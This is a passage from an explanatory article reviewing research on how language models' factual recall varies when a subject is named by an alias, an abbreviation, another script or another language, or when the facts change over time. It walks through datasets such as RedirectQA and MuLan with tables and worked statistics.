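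Incompatible answers are more informative because at least one must be wrong, whether the entity is famous or obscure. The user still doesn't know which one, and both may be wrong.

Asking a different model may be a better check than trying another wording. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. These were general trivia and science questions. The overlap could be larger for rare entities if both models learned from the same few pages or fall back on the same famous name.

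## Aliases, abbreviations and former names

The tests so far reword the question but keep the subject's name. Changing only the name can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. The example comes from Nishida and colleagues, whose 2026 dataset, RedirectQA, tests how much a subject's name affects factual answers.

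### How RedirectQA works

Wikipedia has redirect pages, which take a reader who looks up one name to an article with a different title. "NYT", for example, leads to "The New York Times". Wikipedia's editors label many redirects by category, and the label for "NYT" is "initialism". Nishida and colleagues chose 33 categories by hand. They left out those that don't give another name for the same thing, such as redirects from a book's title to its author's article. They sorted the rest into three types:

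- alternative names and abbreviations (8,667 names), such as "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" for Stevie Wonder
- spelling variants (4,928), such as "Nicolas Sarközy" for Nicolas Sarkozy
- typical errors (2,884), such as "Christian Ronaldo" for Cristiano Ronaldo

Some names belong to more than one type, so the total of 15,888 is less than the sum of the three counts. These names refer to the subjects of 14,672 Wikidata facts in the 16 relations that PopQA uses. Each name gives a pair of questions that differ only in whether they use the canonical name or the redirect, and that have the same correct answer.

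Nishida and colleagues removed redirects that matched another entity's English label in Wikidata, but some ambiguity probably remains. The dataset includes 977 surnames and 395 given names, and a surname that redirects to one person's article may still refer to several people in a model's training text.

The study tested 13 models. Ten of them, with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters, have public training text: four Pythia models, two from the OpenSciRef project and four from the OLMo 2 family. The other three are Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-30B and GPT-4o-mini. Each prompt began with 15 worked examples, one from each of the other relations, and all the examples used canonical names.

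Answers have aliases too, such as "Britain" for the United Kingdom. RedirectQA counts an answer as correct if it contains any listed name of the correct object, although the lists may be incomplete. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) also tries accepting every alias of the answer, and notes that earlier tests of this kind had apparently not analysed aliases of the subject.

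RedirectQA measures consistency by comparing whether answers are correct, so two different wrong answers count as consistent. For relations such as occupation and genre, a change from one right answer to another may count as an error, because the test checks answers against only one correct object.

### Facts lost and gained under an alias

Before building RedirectQA, Nishida and colleagues ran a pilot in which they added redirects to the facts in PopQA. They tested Pythia-12B on 14,489 pairs of questions:

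| | Right under the canonical name | Wrong under the canonical name |
|---|---|---|
| **Right under the alias** | 4,285 | 608 |
| **Wrong under the alias** | 2,821 | 6,775 |

Replacing the canonical name with an alias changed whether the model answered correctly in 3,429 pairs (23.7%). The model was right under the canonical name in 7,106 pairs, and in 2,821 of these (40%) it was wrong under the alias. Of the pairs in which it was wrong under the canonical name, it was right under the alias in 608 (8%). The pairs cover 4,292 facts with an average of 3.4 aliases each, so subjects with many aliases have more influence on these figures.

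If a new name only added random variation, the model would gain about as many facts as it lost. It lost almost five times as many, and its accuracy fell from 49% to 34%, so the aliases were harder in general. Still, success under one name was a good guide to success under the other. If the two had been unrelated, the outcome would have changed in about half of the pairs:

0.49 × 0.66 + 0.51 × 0.34 = 50%

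The 76.3% of pairs with an unchanged outcome is not comparable with paraphrase consistency, because it includes 6,775 pairs in which both answers were wrong but may have differed from each other. The model gave the same answer in somewhere between about 30% of all pairs (if those wrong answers never matched) and about 76% (if they always did).

### Which names cause the most trouble

In the main test, the models were most consistent on spelling variants and least consistent on alternative names and abbreviations, with typical errors generally in between. Initialisms such as "NYT" were especially hard. Long forms were easier, possibly because they tend to keep parts of the canonical name, as "Kevin James Kiermaier" does for Kevin Kiermaier. Larger models were often, but not always, more consistent than smaller ones in the same family, and even GPT-4o-mini changed some of its outcomes. The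 dataset contains 1,029 birth names and 979 former names, but Nishida and colleagues don't report separate results for them.

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2025) give detailed counts for an earlier, smaller version of the dataset in a Japanese-language paper, *Wikipediaリダイレクト情報を活用したエンティティベース質問応答データセットの構築*. They tested only Pythia-12B and required its answers to match the correct answer exactly. The percentages in the third and fifth columns are calculated from their counts.

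| Type of name | Pairs | Right under the canonical name | Of these, wrong under the alias | All pairs with a changed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spelling variants | 7,104 | 42.6% | 15.8% | 10.0% |
| typical errors | 705 | 25.7% | 28.7% | 10.4% |
| alternative names and abbreviations | 4,731 | 23.6% | 31.4% | 12.0% |

Among facts that the model got right under the canonical name, an alternative name was twice as likely as a spelling variant to produce a wrong answer. The type of name seems hardly to matter in the last column, but that column also includes facts that the model already got wrong under the canonical name. Those facts make up about three-quarters of the pairs with errors or alternative names, and the model usually stayed wrong on them. The difference between errors and alternative names could easily be chance, because the model was right under the canonical name in only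 181 of the pairs with errors.

The three types also involve different entities. A name with an accent has an obvious spelling variant, while a writer with several pen names has more alternative names. Comparing a spelling variant and an abbreviation for the same subject would show more clearly which kind of change does more harm.

The 2025 paper is inconsistent about short and long names. In its tables, 87% of correct answers stayed correct after a change to a short name and 63% after a change to a long one, but its text describes long names as easier. The later results match the text, so the two tables are probably swapped.

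Some wrong answers look like defaults. A model that doesn't connect an unfamiliar name with anyone can still produce a common occupation. Pythia-12B answered "actor" for both Jack Back and "Stan Covaleski", a misspelling of the baseball player Stan Coveleski. In other cases the name itself may suggest the answer. The model correctly named Warren Buffett as the father of "Howard Graham Buffett", but for "Howard G. Buffett" it answered "Howard Buffett".

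### When the alias works better

Sometimes a model answers correctly for an alias but not for the canonical name. Pythia-12B gave the occupation of the musician George Clanton as boxer, but gave it as singer when the question called him Mirror Kisses, a name he has also recorded under. It also answered "baseball" for the sport of José García Castro, but correctly answered "soccer" when the question called him "Pepillo II".

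Lucky guesses probably account for some of these gains, since "singer" and "soccer" are common answers. But Wikipedia's editors choose titles that readers will recognise and search for, and a model's training text may link a particular fact more often to an alias than to the title. A test that uses only canonical names can therefore miss both facts that a model could give under an alias and failures that would appear under one.

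Nishida and colleagues repeated the 2026 test with a second template for each relation, a paraphrase of the first written by GPT-4o, to check that the results didn't depend on one form of question. Accuracy varied somewhat, but the differences between models and between types of name were largely the same. They don't report how often switching templates alone changed the outcome, so it's unclear from this test whether names or wordings matter more.

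### How often the text mentions an entity and each of its names

Popular entities have more mentions in training text, but those mentions are spread over several names. A model might learn facts separately for each name. If so, text that uses the name "Pelé" shouldn't help it answer questions about "Edson Arantes do Nascimento".

Nishida and colleagues looked for evidence in the training text of the ten open models, using the whole collection for Pythia and OpenSciRef and a sample of 10% of the documents for OLMo 2. With entity linking software, they counted the mentions of each entity under any name (entity frequency) and under the exact name in the question (name frequency).

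Accuracy rose with both entity frequency and name frequency. For Pythia-12B's answers to questions with aliases, the correlations were 0.196 and 0.146 respectively. The two frequencies also rise together, so either could be predicting accuracy only because it is related to the other.

The researchers used partial correlation to separate entity frequency from name frequency. To test entity frequency, they fitted straight lines predicting accuracy and entity frequency from name frequency, then correlated the errors of the two predictions. In effect, this shows whether accuracy is higher for more frequently mentioned entities when their names are equally common. All frequencies are logarithms, so going from 10 mentions to 100 counts as much as from 100 to 1,000.

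With E for entity frequency, N for name frequency and A for accuracy, the formula is

r(E,A | N) = [r(E,A) − r(E,N) × r(N,A)] ÷ √([1 − r(E,N)²] × [1 − r(N,A)²])

The published results for Pythia-12B imply that r(E,N) is about 0.46 for aliases. The partial correlation for entity frequency is then

(0.196 − 0.46 × 0.146) ÷ √(0.788 × 0.979) = 0.129 ÷ 0.878 = 0.15

Entity frequency keeps most of its correlation with accuracy after controlling for name frequency. The table shows partial correlations for five of the ten models. Each column gives the correlation between one kind of frequency and accuracy, controlling for the other kind.

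| Model | Canonical names: entity frequency | Canonical names: name frequency | Aliases: entity frequency | Aliases: name frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.161 | −0.050 | 0.091 | 0.070 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.148 | −0.009 | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OpenSciRef-1.7B | 0.125 | 0.000 | 0.151 | 0.033 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.182 | −0.069 | 0.125 | 0.084 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.113 | −0.032 | 0.065 | 0.114 |

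For questions that use an entity's canonical name, name frequency adds little or nothing to what entity frequency already predicts about a model's answers. Entity frequency also counts mentions under other names, so text that uses an alias seems to help a model answer under the canonical name. This is hard to explain if the model stores a separate copy of each fact for each name.

For aliases, the entity's frequency and the alias's own frequency usually both predict accuracy. In OLMo-2-32B, the alias's own frequency was the better predictor, so having more parameters doesn't necessarily make a model less dependent on the particular name. When Nishida and colleagues kept only aliases with more than ten mentions, entity frequency still predicted accuracy in all ten models, so a few extremely rare names didn't cause the effect.

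The correlations are weak. A partial correlation of 0.15 corresponds to about 2% of the variation in accuracy that name frequency leaves unexplained. The analysis also excludes names for which the software found no mentions. For Pythia, only 4,284 of the 30,560 combinations of fact and name remained, and many of the excluded ones must involve rare aliases.

Entity linking errors could produce part of the pattern. If the software misses many mentions of a name, the count for that name is a poor measure of how often the model saw it. The total count across the entity's names may then make up for some of the missing information, and so predict accuracy even if the model learns each name separately. The results therefore suggest that the model shares some knowledge between names, but they don't show how much.

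### Recognising that two names match

A model might fail when a prompt uses an alias because it doesn't recognise that the alias belongs to the subject. Nishida and colleagues tested this by asking Pythia-12B yes-or-no questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" For each true pair of names, they made two false pairs, one by replacing a random character in a name and the other by using a different entity with a similar meaning.

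The model was right on 33.4% of the true pairs and 71.1% of the false ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, so that the larger number of false pairs doesn't dominate:

(0.334 + 0.711) ÷ 2 = 0.522

A model that always answered "no" would score 0.5. Pythia-12B answered "yes" to 33% of the true pairs and 29% of the false ones, so it barely distinguished them.

These results don't match the pattern in the factual questions. Balanced accuracy was only 0.507 for spelling variants, the type on which factual answers were most consistent. Initialisms and long names had similar scores, although initialisms were much harder in the factual test.

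The test may be part of the problem. A name with one random character replaced is a plausible misspelling, so a model isn't clearly wrong to accept it as one. Pythia-12B also wasn't trained as an assistant and may be poor at yes-or-no questions in general. Its low score is therefore weak evidence that it fails to connect the names when it answers factual questions.

### Pooling results from several names

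*Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a score called KaRR to combine a model's results under many names into one estimate of what it knows. In the paper's opening example, Alpaca-7B correctly gave William Shakespeare's job as playwright but answered "boatman" when the prompt used his nickname, Swan of Avon.

KaRR measures how much more probable the correct answer becomes when the prompt contains both the subject and the relation. In simplified form,

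KaRR = P(answer | subject, relation) ÷ √[P(answer | subject) × P(answer | relation)]

The numerator combines the model's probabilities over the subject's names and several templates, and counts any name of the answer, such as "playwright" or "dramatist". The first term under the root is the probability of the answer when the prompt names the subject without specifying the relation, as in "Shakespeare married a". The second is the probability of the answer when the prompt gives the relation for subjects in general. Dividing by these terms lowers the score of answers that the subject's name or the template alone would suggest.

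Suppose a model gives "playwright" a probability of 60% after "William Shakespeare" and 0% after "Swan of Avon", and the two names have equal weight. The numerator of the KaRR score is then 30%. If both terms under the root in the denominator are 2%, the score is 0.30 ÷ 0.02 = 15, compared with 30 if both names had given 60%. Dong and colleagues count a fact as known when its score passes a fixed threshold, so with any threshold below 15 this fact would count as known even though one of the names never works. KaRR therefore gives a fuller estimate of knowledge than a single prompt, but it doesn't require a model to be right under every name, whereas consistent accuracy requires it to be right under every wording.

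KaRR uses a collection of about 1.35 million aliases for 968,000 subjects, and 3,488 templates for 600 relations. On 410 facts, it agreed better with human assessments than older methods did. Its Kendall's τ, a measure of how closely two rankings agree, was 0.43, compared with 0.22 for ParaRel and 0.17 for LAMA. A simpler method that used the same aliases and templates scored 0.32. Some of the improvement over ParaRel may therefore come from the wider range of names and wordings, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the subject's names from that of the other changes.

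LMCrawl, a method for extracting facts from a language model, uses aliases to find more facts. Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, tried it on text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model. They had the model complete prompts such as "Alan Turing is also known as" and sampled three answers to each. They then asked for facts under each name and pooled the results.

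In a test on 20 entities, adding aliases raised the average number of verified facts per entity from 10.2 to 12.2, while the share of extracted facts that were true fell slightly, from 82.9% to 80.6%. Apart from generating the aliases, this version always took the model's most probable output, so the additional facts came from the change of name and not from repeated random attempts. The sample was small and the number of facts varied widely between entities, but the result fits the finding that an alias sometimes works where the canonical name fails. Aliases can also introduce mistakes. For example, the model generated "The father of computing" for Turing, but people also give that title to Charles Babbage.

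### Editing a fact under one name

Researchers also use knowledge editing to test aliases. They change a model's answer to one factual question, then check whether the model gives the new answer when the question uses another name for the subject. If it does, that suggests both names lead to the same stored fact.

*Editing Large Language Models* (2023) compares the effects of rewording the question and replacing its subject with an alias or synonym. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022, gave the new answer. ROME and MEMIT change the model's parameters, while IKE puts the new fact in the prompt instead.

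| Method | Edited question | Reworded question | Alias or synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.3 | 95.5 | 44.6 |
| MEMIT | 77.3 | 71.4 | 31.0 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 99.95 | 85.5 |

After edits with ROME, the new answer nearly always survived rewording but appeared for fewer than half of the subject's other names. An edit can therefore work across wordings and still depend heavily on the subject's name. This doesn't prove that names matter more than wording in general, because the rewordings often involve only minor changes.

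High scores under an alias also need checking. On this dataset, IKE left only 60% of answers to unrelated questions unchanged, so the model may sometimes repeat the new answer regardless of the question. Fine-tuning part of GPT-J, a smaller model, produced the new answer under 73% of aliases or synonyms, but preserved only 13% of the other facts tested about the same subjects.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) found much better results with RippleEdits, their test in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. For example, after editing a fact about the musician Prince's siblings, they asked about the sibling of "Prince Roger Nelson". The new answer appeared in at least 86.8% of alias tests for every combination of model, editing method and group of facts. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) still uses this alias test.

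The difference may come from how they chose the questions. They counted only successful edits, and only test questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. This favours aliases that the model already connected with the subject. The high scores suggest that, for these aliases, changing a fact under one name usually changes it under the other, which would be surprising if the model stored the fact separately under each name. But many aliases contain the canonical name, as "Prince Roger Nelson" contains "Prince", so the edit may carry over because of the shared word.

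*UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests aliases on a much larger range of subjects, both alone and combined with other changes, such as reversing the relation. Most editing methods did worse on the combinations. In one example, the edit itself includes the phrase "also known as geotechnics" to describe geotechnical engineering, and the test question is about geotechnics. A model can learn the link between the names from this edit, so a correct answer wouldn't show that it already knew they were linked.

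## Names in other scripts and languages

The alias tests above used English questions. Tests in other languages often change several things at once, as the Greek name for Greece shows:

- **Script:** Ελλάδα and Ellada are the same word in Greek and Latin letters. Converting a word from one script to another in this way is transliteration.
- **Translation:** Ellada and Greece are different words for the same country, both in Latin letters.
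- **Language of the question:** "What is the capital of Greece?" becomes "Ποια είναι η πρωτεύουσα της Ελλάδας;". The name, the script and the words for the relation all change, the name takes a grammatical ending, and the expected answer is Αθήνα instead of Athens.

A change of script can break the link between a name and a fact because it changes the tokens a model receives. Models split text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of mostly common strings. A common name may be a single token, while a rare one is split into many short pieces that also occur in unrelated words. Ελλάδα and Ellada share no tokens, so a model can't match them by spelling and has to learn the connection from its training text.

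Splitting a name into more tokens doesn't always make models perform worse. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) found that models did worst on Arabic names that formed a single token, especially when that token was also an ordinary word. The tests required models to find names and answers in a text, not to recall facts.

A translated name is a different string even when the script stays the same, so the model must again learn to link both names to the same entity. Translating the whole question adds other risks. The model may handle the relation less well in the new language, default to different answers, or have learned the answer but not its name in that language.

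### Rewording within one language

The earliest of these tests kept the names fixed and changed only the template. In *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, Fierro and Søgaard (2022) machine-translated ParaRel's templates into 45 languages to make mParaRel, then tested two early multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, in each language separately. Paraphrase consistency averaged 43% for both models, compared with 53% for mBERT in English. The table gives mBERT's results in three languages as percentages.

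| Language | Consistency | Accuracy | Pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53 | 35 | 28 |
| Simplified Chinese | 51 | 27 | 20 |
| Japanese | 52 | 15 | 10 |

mBERT looks almost as consistent in Japanese as in English, but this is partly because it kept giving the same common wrong answer. Adding just a full stop to the prompt raised consistency by 3 points in Japanese and lowered it by 5 in Chinese.

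### Asking the same question in two languages

Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, took questions from two existing multilingual datasets and kept only those available in all 17 languages they tested. Each question had about ten candidate answers, and they compared how a model ranked these in two languages, whether or not its first choice was right. Their score, RankC, is

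RankC = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃ + …

where P₁ is 1 if the first choices match and 0 if they don't, P₂ is the share of the top two candidates that the lists have in common, and so on. With ten candidates, the weights are about 63%, 23%, 9% and then smaller amounts. If two lists differ only in the order of the first two answers, the score is therefore 37%.

BLOOM-3b, a 3-billion-parameter model from 2022, had an average RankC of 25%, which is low given that two random orderings of ten candidates would average about 16%. Languages that share a script, such as English and Vietnamese or Russian and Ukrainian, tended to score higher. A BLOOM model five times the size of the smallest one tested had an accuracy of 26%, compared with 21% for the smallest, but its RankC was only about 2 points higher.

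The problem persists in newer models. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) tested four models, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 4 Maverick, and found their answers "systematically unstable" across languages. The test also varied the templates and sampled answers at random, so some variation would have appeared even within one language.

Training can help, but accuracy and consistency don't always improve together. Von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) compared training methods on 60,000 facts in 12 languages in *PolyFact*. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy on questions like those in the training data, but not the highest consistency. The gains from the method that raised consistency most didn't carry over to free-form answers.

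### Translation errors and the answer's name

Some of the apparent loss of knowledge in other languages comes from bad translations. MLAMA, a version of LAMA in 53 languages, translates templates and names separately and then joins them. In Russian, this produces a masculine verb for the female mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* tested Llama-2-7B on both such prompts and sentences translated whole by Google Translate. The model had to rank the right answer above as many as 50 wrong ones.

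Whole-sentence translation raised accuracy from 58% to 67% in Czech and from 55% to 79% in Indonesian, but made almost no difference in Croatian. One Czech template used "kapitál", which means financial capital, for "capital". Correcting the word raised the model's accuracy in naming capitals from 52% to 89%. Testing only with the first translation would have greatly underestimated the model's factual knowledge.

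Google Translate also chose different names for some subjects, such as "Lev Nikolaevich Tolstoi" instead of the more bureaucratic "Tolstoi, Lev Nikolaevich". The study found that how the prompt named the subject had no significant effect. For Russian personal names, accuracy rose by 1 to 6 points depending on the relation. Keeping the English titles of books and films seemed to help in Czech and Croatian but not in Ukrainian. The lack of a significant effect is weak evidence that names don't matter, because the rest of the sentence often changed too and the study didn't try every alias.

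Accepting all aliases of the answer had a clearer effect. With the original templates, scores rose from 51% to 57% in Russian, 49% to 54% in Ukrainian, 58% to 63% in Czech and 71% to 74% in Croatian. Part of the rise may be due to chance, since each additional accepted name gives a right answer another way to rank first.

The Chinese results suggest that the way a subject's name is written can affect accuracy. Accuracy rose from 2% with templates to 6% with whole sentences, and most of the gain came from sentences that kept a name's Latin spelling or added it in brackets.

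### Changing only the name

A few experiments keep the question in one language and change only the name in it. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (Ai, Ihsani and Kan, 2025) replaced the subject of English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of ___" with its name in one of 52 other languages, then compared the model's top predictions for the two versions. In XLM-R and two Llama 3 models, a difference in script lowered consistency more than a difference in language family or region. The mT5 and mT0 model families were less sensitive to all three differences.

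The effect of script may be smaller than it appears. Many names are spelled the same in English and other Latin-script languages, such as "Albert Einstein" in German. Replacing such a name with its version in the other language leaves the prompt unchanged, so the predictions must match.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, did the reverse, putting English names into questions in 16 other languages. In a Japanese question about the capital of France, for example, they either replaced フランス with "France" or added "France" in brackets after it. Their consistency score takes the facts that a model gets right in at least one of two languages and gives the share it gets right in both. These are their results for five of the 12 models, as percentages:

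| Model | Consistency, original name | English name instead | Both names | Accuracy, original name | Accuracy, both names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 78 | 81 | 83 | 73 | 76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 | 80 | 82 | 71 | 76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67 | 71 | 73 | 65 | 69 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 39 | 52 | 55 | 43 | 56 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 27 | 24 | 28 | 27 | 31 |

Adding the English name helped every model. OLMo-2-13B, which was trained mainly on English text, gained the most. Gains were also larger for languages with non-Latin scripts. Since the rest of the question stayed the same, this is good evidence that some failures come from the name. It doesn't separate the effect of script from that of translation, because replacing フランス with "France" changes both.

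The models could often translate names in facts that they failed to recall in at least one of the two languages. Liu and colleagues counted a fact as aligned if the model could translate its subject or its object in at least one direction. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 99% of the combinations of fact and language pair, but it answered correctly in both languages for only 60%. It could therefore translate at least one name in nearly all of its failures. This standard for alignment is loose, however, and the failures may include facts that the model did not know in any language.

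Models that reason before answering have similar trouble. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tested five of them on local facts that probably appear in only one or a few languages in the training text. Accuracy was 12 to 13 points higher when the question used the same script as the fact's source language, after controlling for the model, the source language and the model's reading ability in the question's language. Sharing a language or language family made no significant further difference.

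They then made three of the models begin their reasoning with a sentence giving the main entity's name in the source language, and compared this with the same opening without the name. The name raised accuracy by 2.1 points when the scripts differed and 0.5 points when they matched. Averaged over the three models, this narrowed the gap between the two kinds of question by roughly a quarter, from about 6.5 points to 5. The effect of the name itself may be smaller, because a name in Cyrillic or Hebrew letters also hints at where the answer comes from.

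Bandarkar and colleagues also trained two models to consider how translation might have altered a name. The gains were small. Qwen3-30B's accuracy on one of the two tests rose from 18.1% to 18.9%.

### Transliterated names

Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026), in *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, put facts into short stories. In one, a person travels to a country on business and has to fill in government forms, and the model must say which official language to use. Replacing the traveller's English name with an Arabic, Japanese, Korean or Chinese name in Latin letters changed accuracy by at most about one point in each of nine models, which might suggest that transliteration hardly matters.

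But the answer depends on the country, whose name stayed the same. The result shows that an unfamiliar traveller's name has little effect on these models' answers. It doesn't show whether they can recall a fact about someone whose name is written in another script.

Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of script more directly in *Same Entity, Different Script*. They collected 601 pairs of names for the same person, such as a pen name and a birth name, with the usual spelling of each name in both Latin letters and Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. They asked models whether the two names in each pair referred to the same person. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered yes.

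| Language of the question | Both names in Devanagari | First in Devanagari, second in Latin | First in Latin, second in Devanagari | Both names in Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marathi | 8.5 | 29.4 | 35.0 | 35.1 |
| Hindi | 16.4 | 45.2 | 52.2 | 41.1 |
| English | 28.2 | 61.3 | 66.0 | 56.3 |

This design separates the script of the names from the language of the question. Writing both names in Latin letters instead of Devanagari raised the score by about 27 points for Marathi questions and 28 for English ones. Asking in English instead of Marathi raised it by about 20 points in either script. The gap between scripts was even larger in a smaller test with Malayalam, which has its own script.

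Much of the failure comes from the model answering "no" too often. Qwen2.5-7B correctly rejected at least 98.6% of the pairs that named different people, whatever the script. When Gopal and colleagues added a constant to the model's score for "yes" on Marathi questions with both names in Devanagari, balanced accuracy rose from 52.5% to 87.9%. The model's scores therefore separated most pairs that named the same person from those that didn't, even when its answers failed to. That doesn't prove it recognised the people, because a simple classifier that only compared the spellings reached 93.3%.

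The study also tested whether the number of tokens explains the gap. Qwen2.5-7B splits the Devanagari names into 16.5 tokens on average and the usual Latin spellings into 5.7. Five automatic transliteration methods reduced the Devanagari average to between 7.7 and 10.4, but didn't reliably improve the answers. They produced spellings such as "jorja iliyata" for George Eliot. Substituting the usual Latin spelling restored performance, so fewer tokens aren't enough if the spelling is unfamiliar. Names split more finely in Devanagari gained more from Latin script, but the correlation was weak (0.15).

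These questions supply both names, so they test whether a model can match names rather than recall facts about the person. There is little direct evidence on how transliteration affects recall. Ai and colleagues tried transliterating Bengali and Arabic names in their fill-in-the-gap sentences. They report no improvement in consistency in the main text, but report in the appendix that two of the four models benefited. For Arabic they used the Buckwalter system, which turns the Arabic name for Paris into "bArys", so the result may reflect the odd spelling as much as the script.

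No study appears to have isolated the effect of script on factual recall using names as people normally write them. Serbian would suit such a test because its speakers write in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, so researchers could change the script of a name without translating it or inventing a spelling.

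## Officeholders, team members and other facts that change

Company ownership, on which BERT-large's answers often disagreed, changes over time, as do many other relations. A country has one prime minister at a time and a footballer has one club, but over the years each has several, and a model learns from text written in all of those years.

### One answer at a time, several over time

For example, *DyKnow* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2024) lists Cristiano Ronaldo's recent clubs from Wikidata as Real Madrid (2009–2018), Juventus (2018–2021), Manchester United (2021–2022) and Al-Nassr (from 2023). A sentence written in 2015 saying that Ronaldo "plays for Real Madrid" was correct at the time and stayed on the web after he left. Many such sentences carry no date, and developers shuffle the text before training. *MULAN* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) points out that sentences that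 name different clubs for a footballer may then look much like sentences that name different neighbours of France.

Different phrases also tend to come from different kinds of text. Match reports use "plays for" throughout a player's stay, so the phrase tends to appear most often with the club where he stayed longest. "Signed for" comes from transfer news, and "is a player at" might come mostly from profiles written in a few particular years. The invented shares below show how often each phrase might appear with each club.

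| Club | "plays for" | "signed for" | "is a player at" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Madrid | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Juventus | 25% | 30% | 40% |
| Manchester United | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Al-Nassr | 10% | 35% | 10% |

A model that always gave the most common club would answer Real Madrid, Al-Nassr and Juventus, so no two wordings would agree. If it drew its answers in proportion to these shares, "plays for" and "signed for" would agree with probability

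0.55 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.35 = 21%

Two draws from "plays for" alone would agree 38.5% of the time. The rest of the gap comes from the phrases favouring different years.

### Outdated, contradictory or both correct

Suppose someone asks about Ronaldo in 2024, using two wordings each time. Mismatched answers can then mean several things, and matching answers can both be wrong:

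| Case | What the wordings ask | Answers | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| outdated answer | his club now | Juventus, Juventus | both wrong |
| contradiction | his club now | Juventus, Al-Nassr | one wrong |
| open date | a club he signed for | Juventus, Al-Nassr | none |
| two teams at once | a team he plays for now | Al-Nassr, Portugal | none |

Paraphrase consistency is 100% for the outdated answer and 0% for the other three cases. To tell these cases apart, a test needs the dates of each answer as well as a list of correct answers. A club that only changes its name is different, because the old and new names are aliases.

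The answer key can also go out of date, and an old key marks an up-to-date answer wrong. For this reason, *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) compares the answer keys of existing tests with current information from the web.

### MuLan

Changing facts differ from fixed ones in two ways: their answers change, and they have more than one answer over time. Fierro and colleagues built MuLan to separate the two. Its 35 Wikidata relations fall into three groups:

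- **Fixed, one answer (12 relations):** such as place of birth and capital.
- **Fixed, several answers (10):** such as shared borders and languages spoken.
- **Changing (13):** such as head of government, head coach and sports team.

The second group is the control. It has about as many answers per subject as the changing group, so a difference between the two should reflect whether the facts change, not how many answers they have. MuLan has about 47,000 combinations of subject and relation, with five templates per relation. Fierro and colleagues tested six models with 7 billion parameters each: LLaMA, Llama-2, Falcon and an instruction-tuned version of each.

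They scored answers by F1, here on a scale from 0 to 100, using the closest match where several answers are correct. Confidence is the probability of the first token of the answer. These are the results for Llama-2:

| Measure | Fixed, one answer | Fixed, several answers | Changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 59.1 | 50.7 | 26.6 |
| Confidence | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Successful updates | 57% | 65% | 73% |

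F1 and confidence fell in the same order in all six models. MuLan accepts any answer that Wikidata lists for the subject, past or present, so outdated answers don't explain the low F1 for changing facts.

The kind of answer explains more of the gap between changing and fixed facts. In seven of the 13 changing relations, such as head coach and chairperson, the answer is a person, while the fixed relations mostly ask for places, languages and other things with fewer possible answers. Averaging the published scores for individual relations gives Llama-2 an F1 of 13 on those seven and 42 on the other six. It therefore scored 24 points lower on changing facts than on fixed facts with several answers, but only 9 points lower when questions about people are excluded. Its F1 for sports teams was 54, above the average for those fixed facts. The subjects of changing facts were also less well known,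 with articles in an average of 65 language editions of Wikipedia, compared with 87 and 103 for the two fixed groups.

MuLan measures accuracy and confidence, so its results are only indirect evidence of agreement between wordings. If a model sampled its answer to each wording from the same probabilities, its expected agreement could not exceed the probability of its most likely answer. For Llama-2, this would limit average consistency to 55%, 41% and 28% in the three groups. But the models in this test always gave their most probable continuation, so a model could give the same answer under all five templates even if that answer had a probability of only 28%. Comparing the answers across templates would show how consistent the models were.

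Fierro and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal state distinguishes changing facts from fixed ones. They trained a simple classifier on the last layer's activity for some relations and tested it on others. It was right 85% to 89% of the time when the fixed facts had one answer, and 74% to 88% when they had several. A classifier that saw only the words of the templates reached 64% and 60% in the same two cases. The models therefore represent something beyond the template's wording that correlates with whether a fact changes. This may partly be the type of answer, since the sentences included the answer, and a person's name would often indicate a changing relation.

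The updates used facts that a model had answered correctly and confidently. The model was then given prompts of the form "Imagine that [altered fact]. Then [query]", and an update succeeded if it gave the altered answer. Changing facts were easier to update than both kinds of fixed fact in four of the six models, but the original LLaMA showed the reverse order. Some models had fewer than 200 test facts, so small differences mean little.

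Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) repeated these tests in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*. They found the same order for F1 and confidence in Llama-2 and Falcon, though with lower scores. Results for updates were mixed in the newer Gemma 3 models. Changing facts were easier to update than fixed single-answer facts in the 4-billion-parameter model (47% against 38%), but the two were nearly equal in the 1-billion and 12-billion models.

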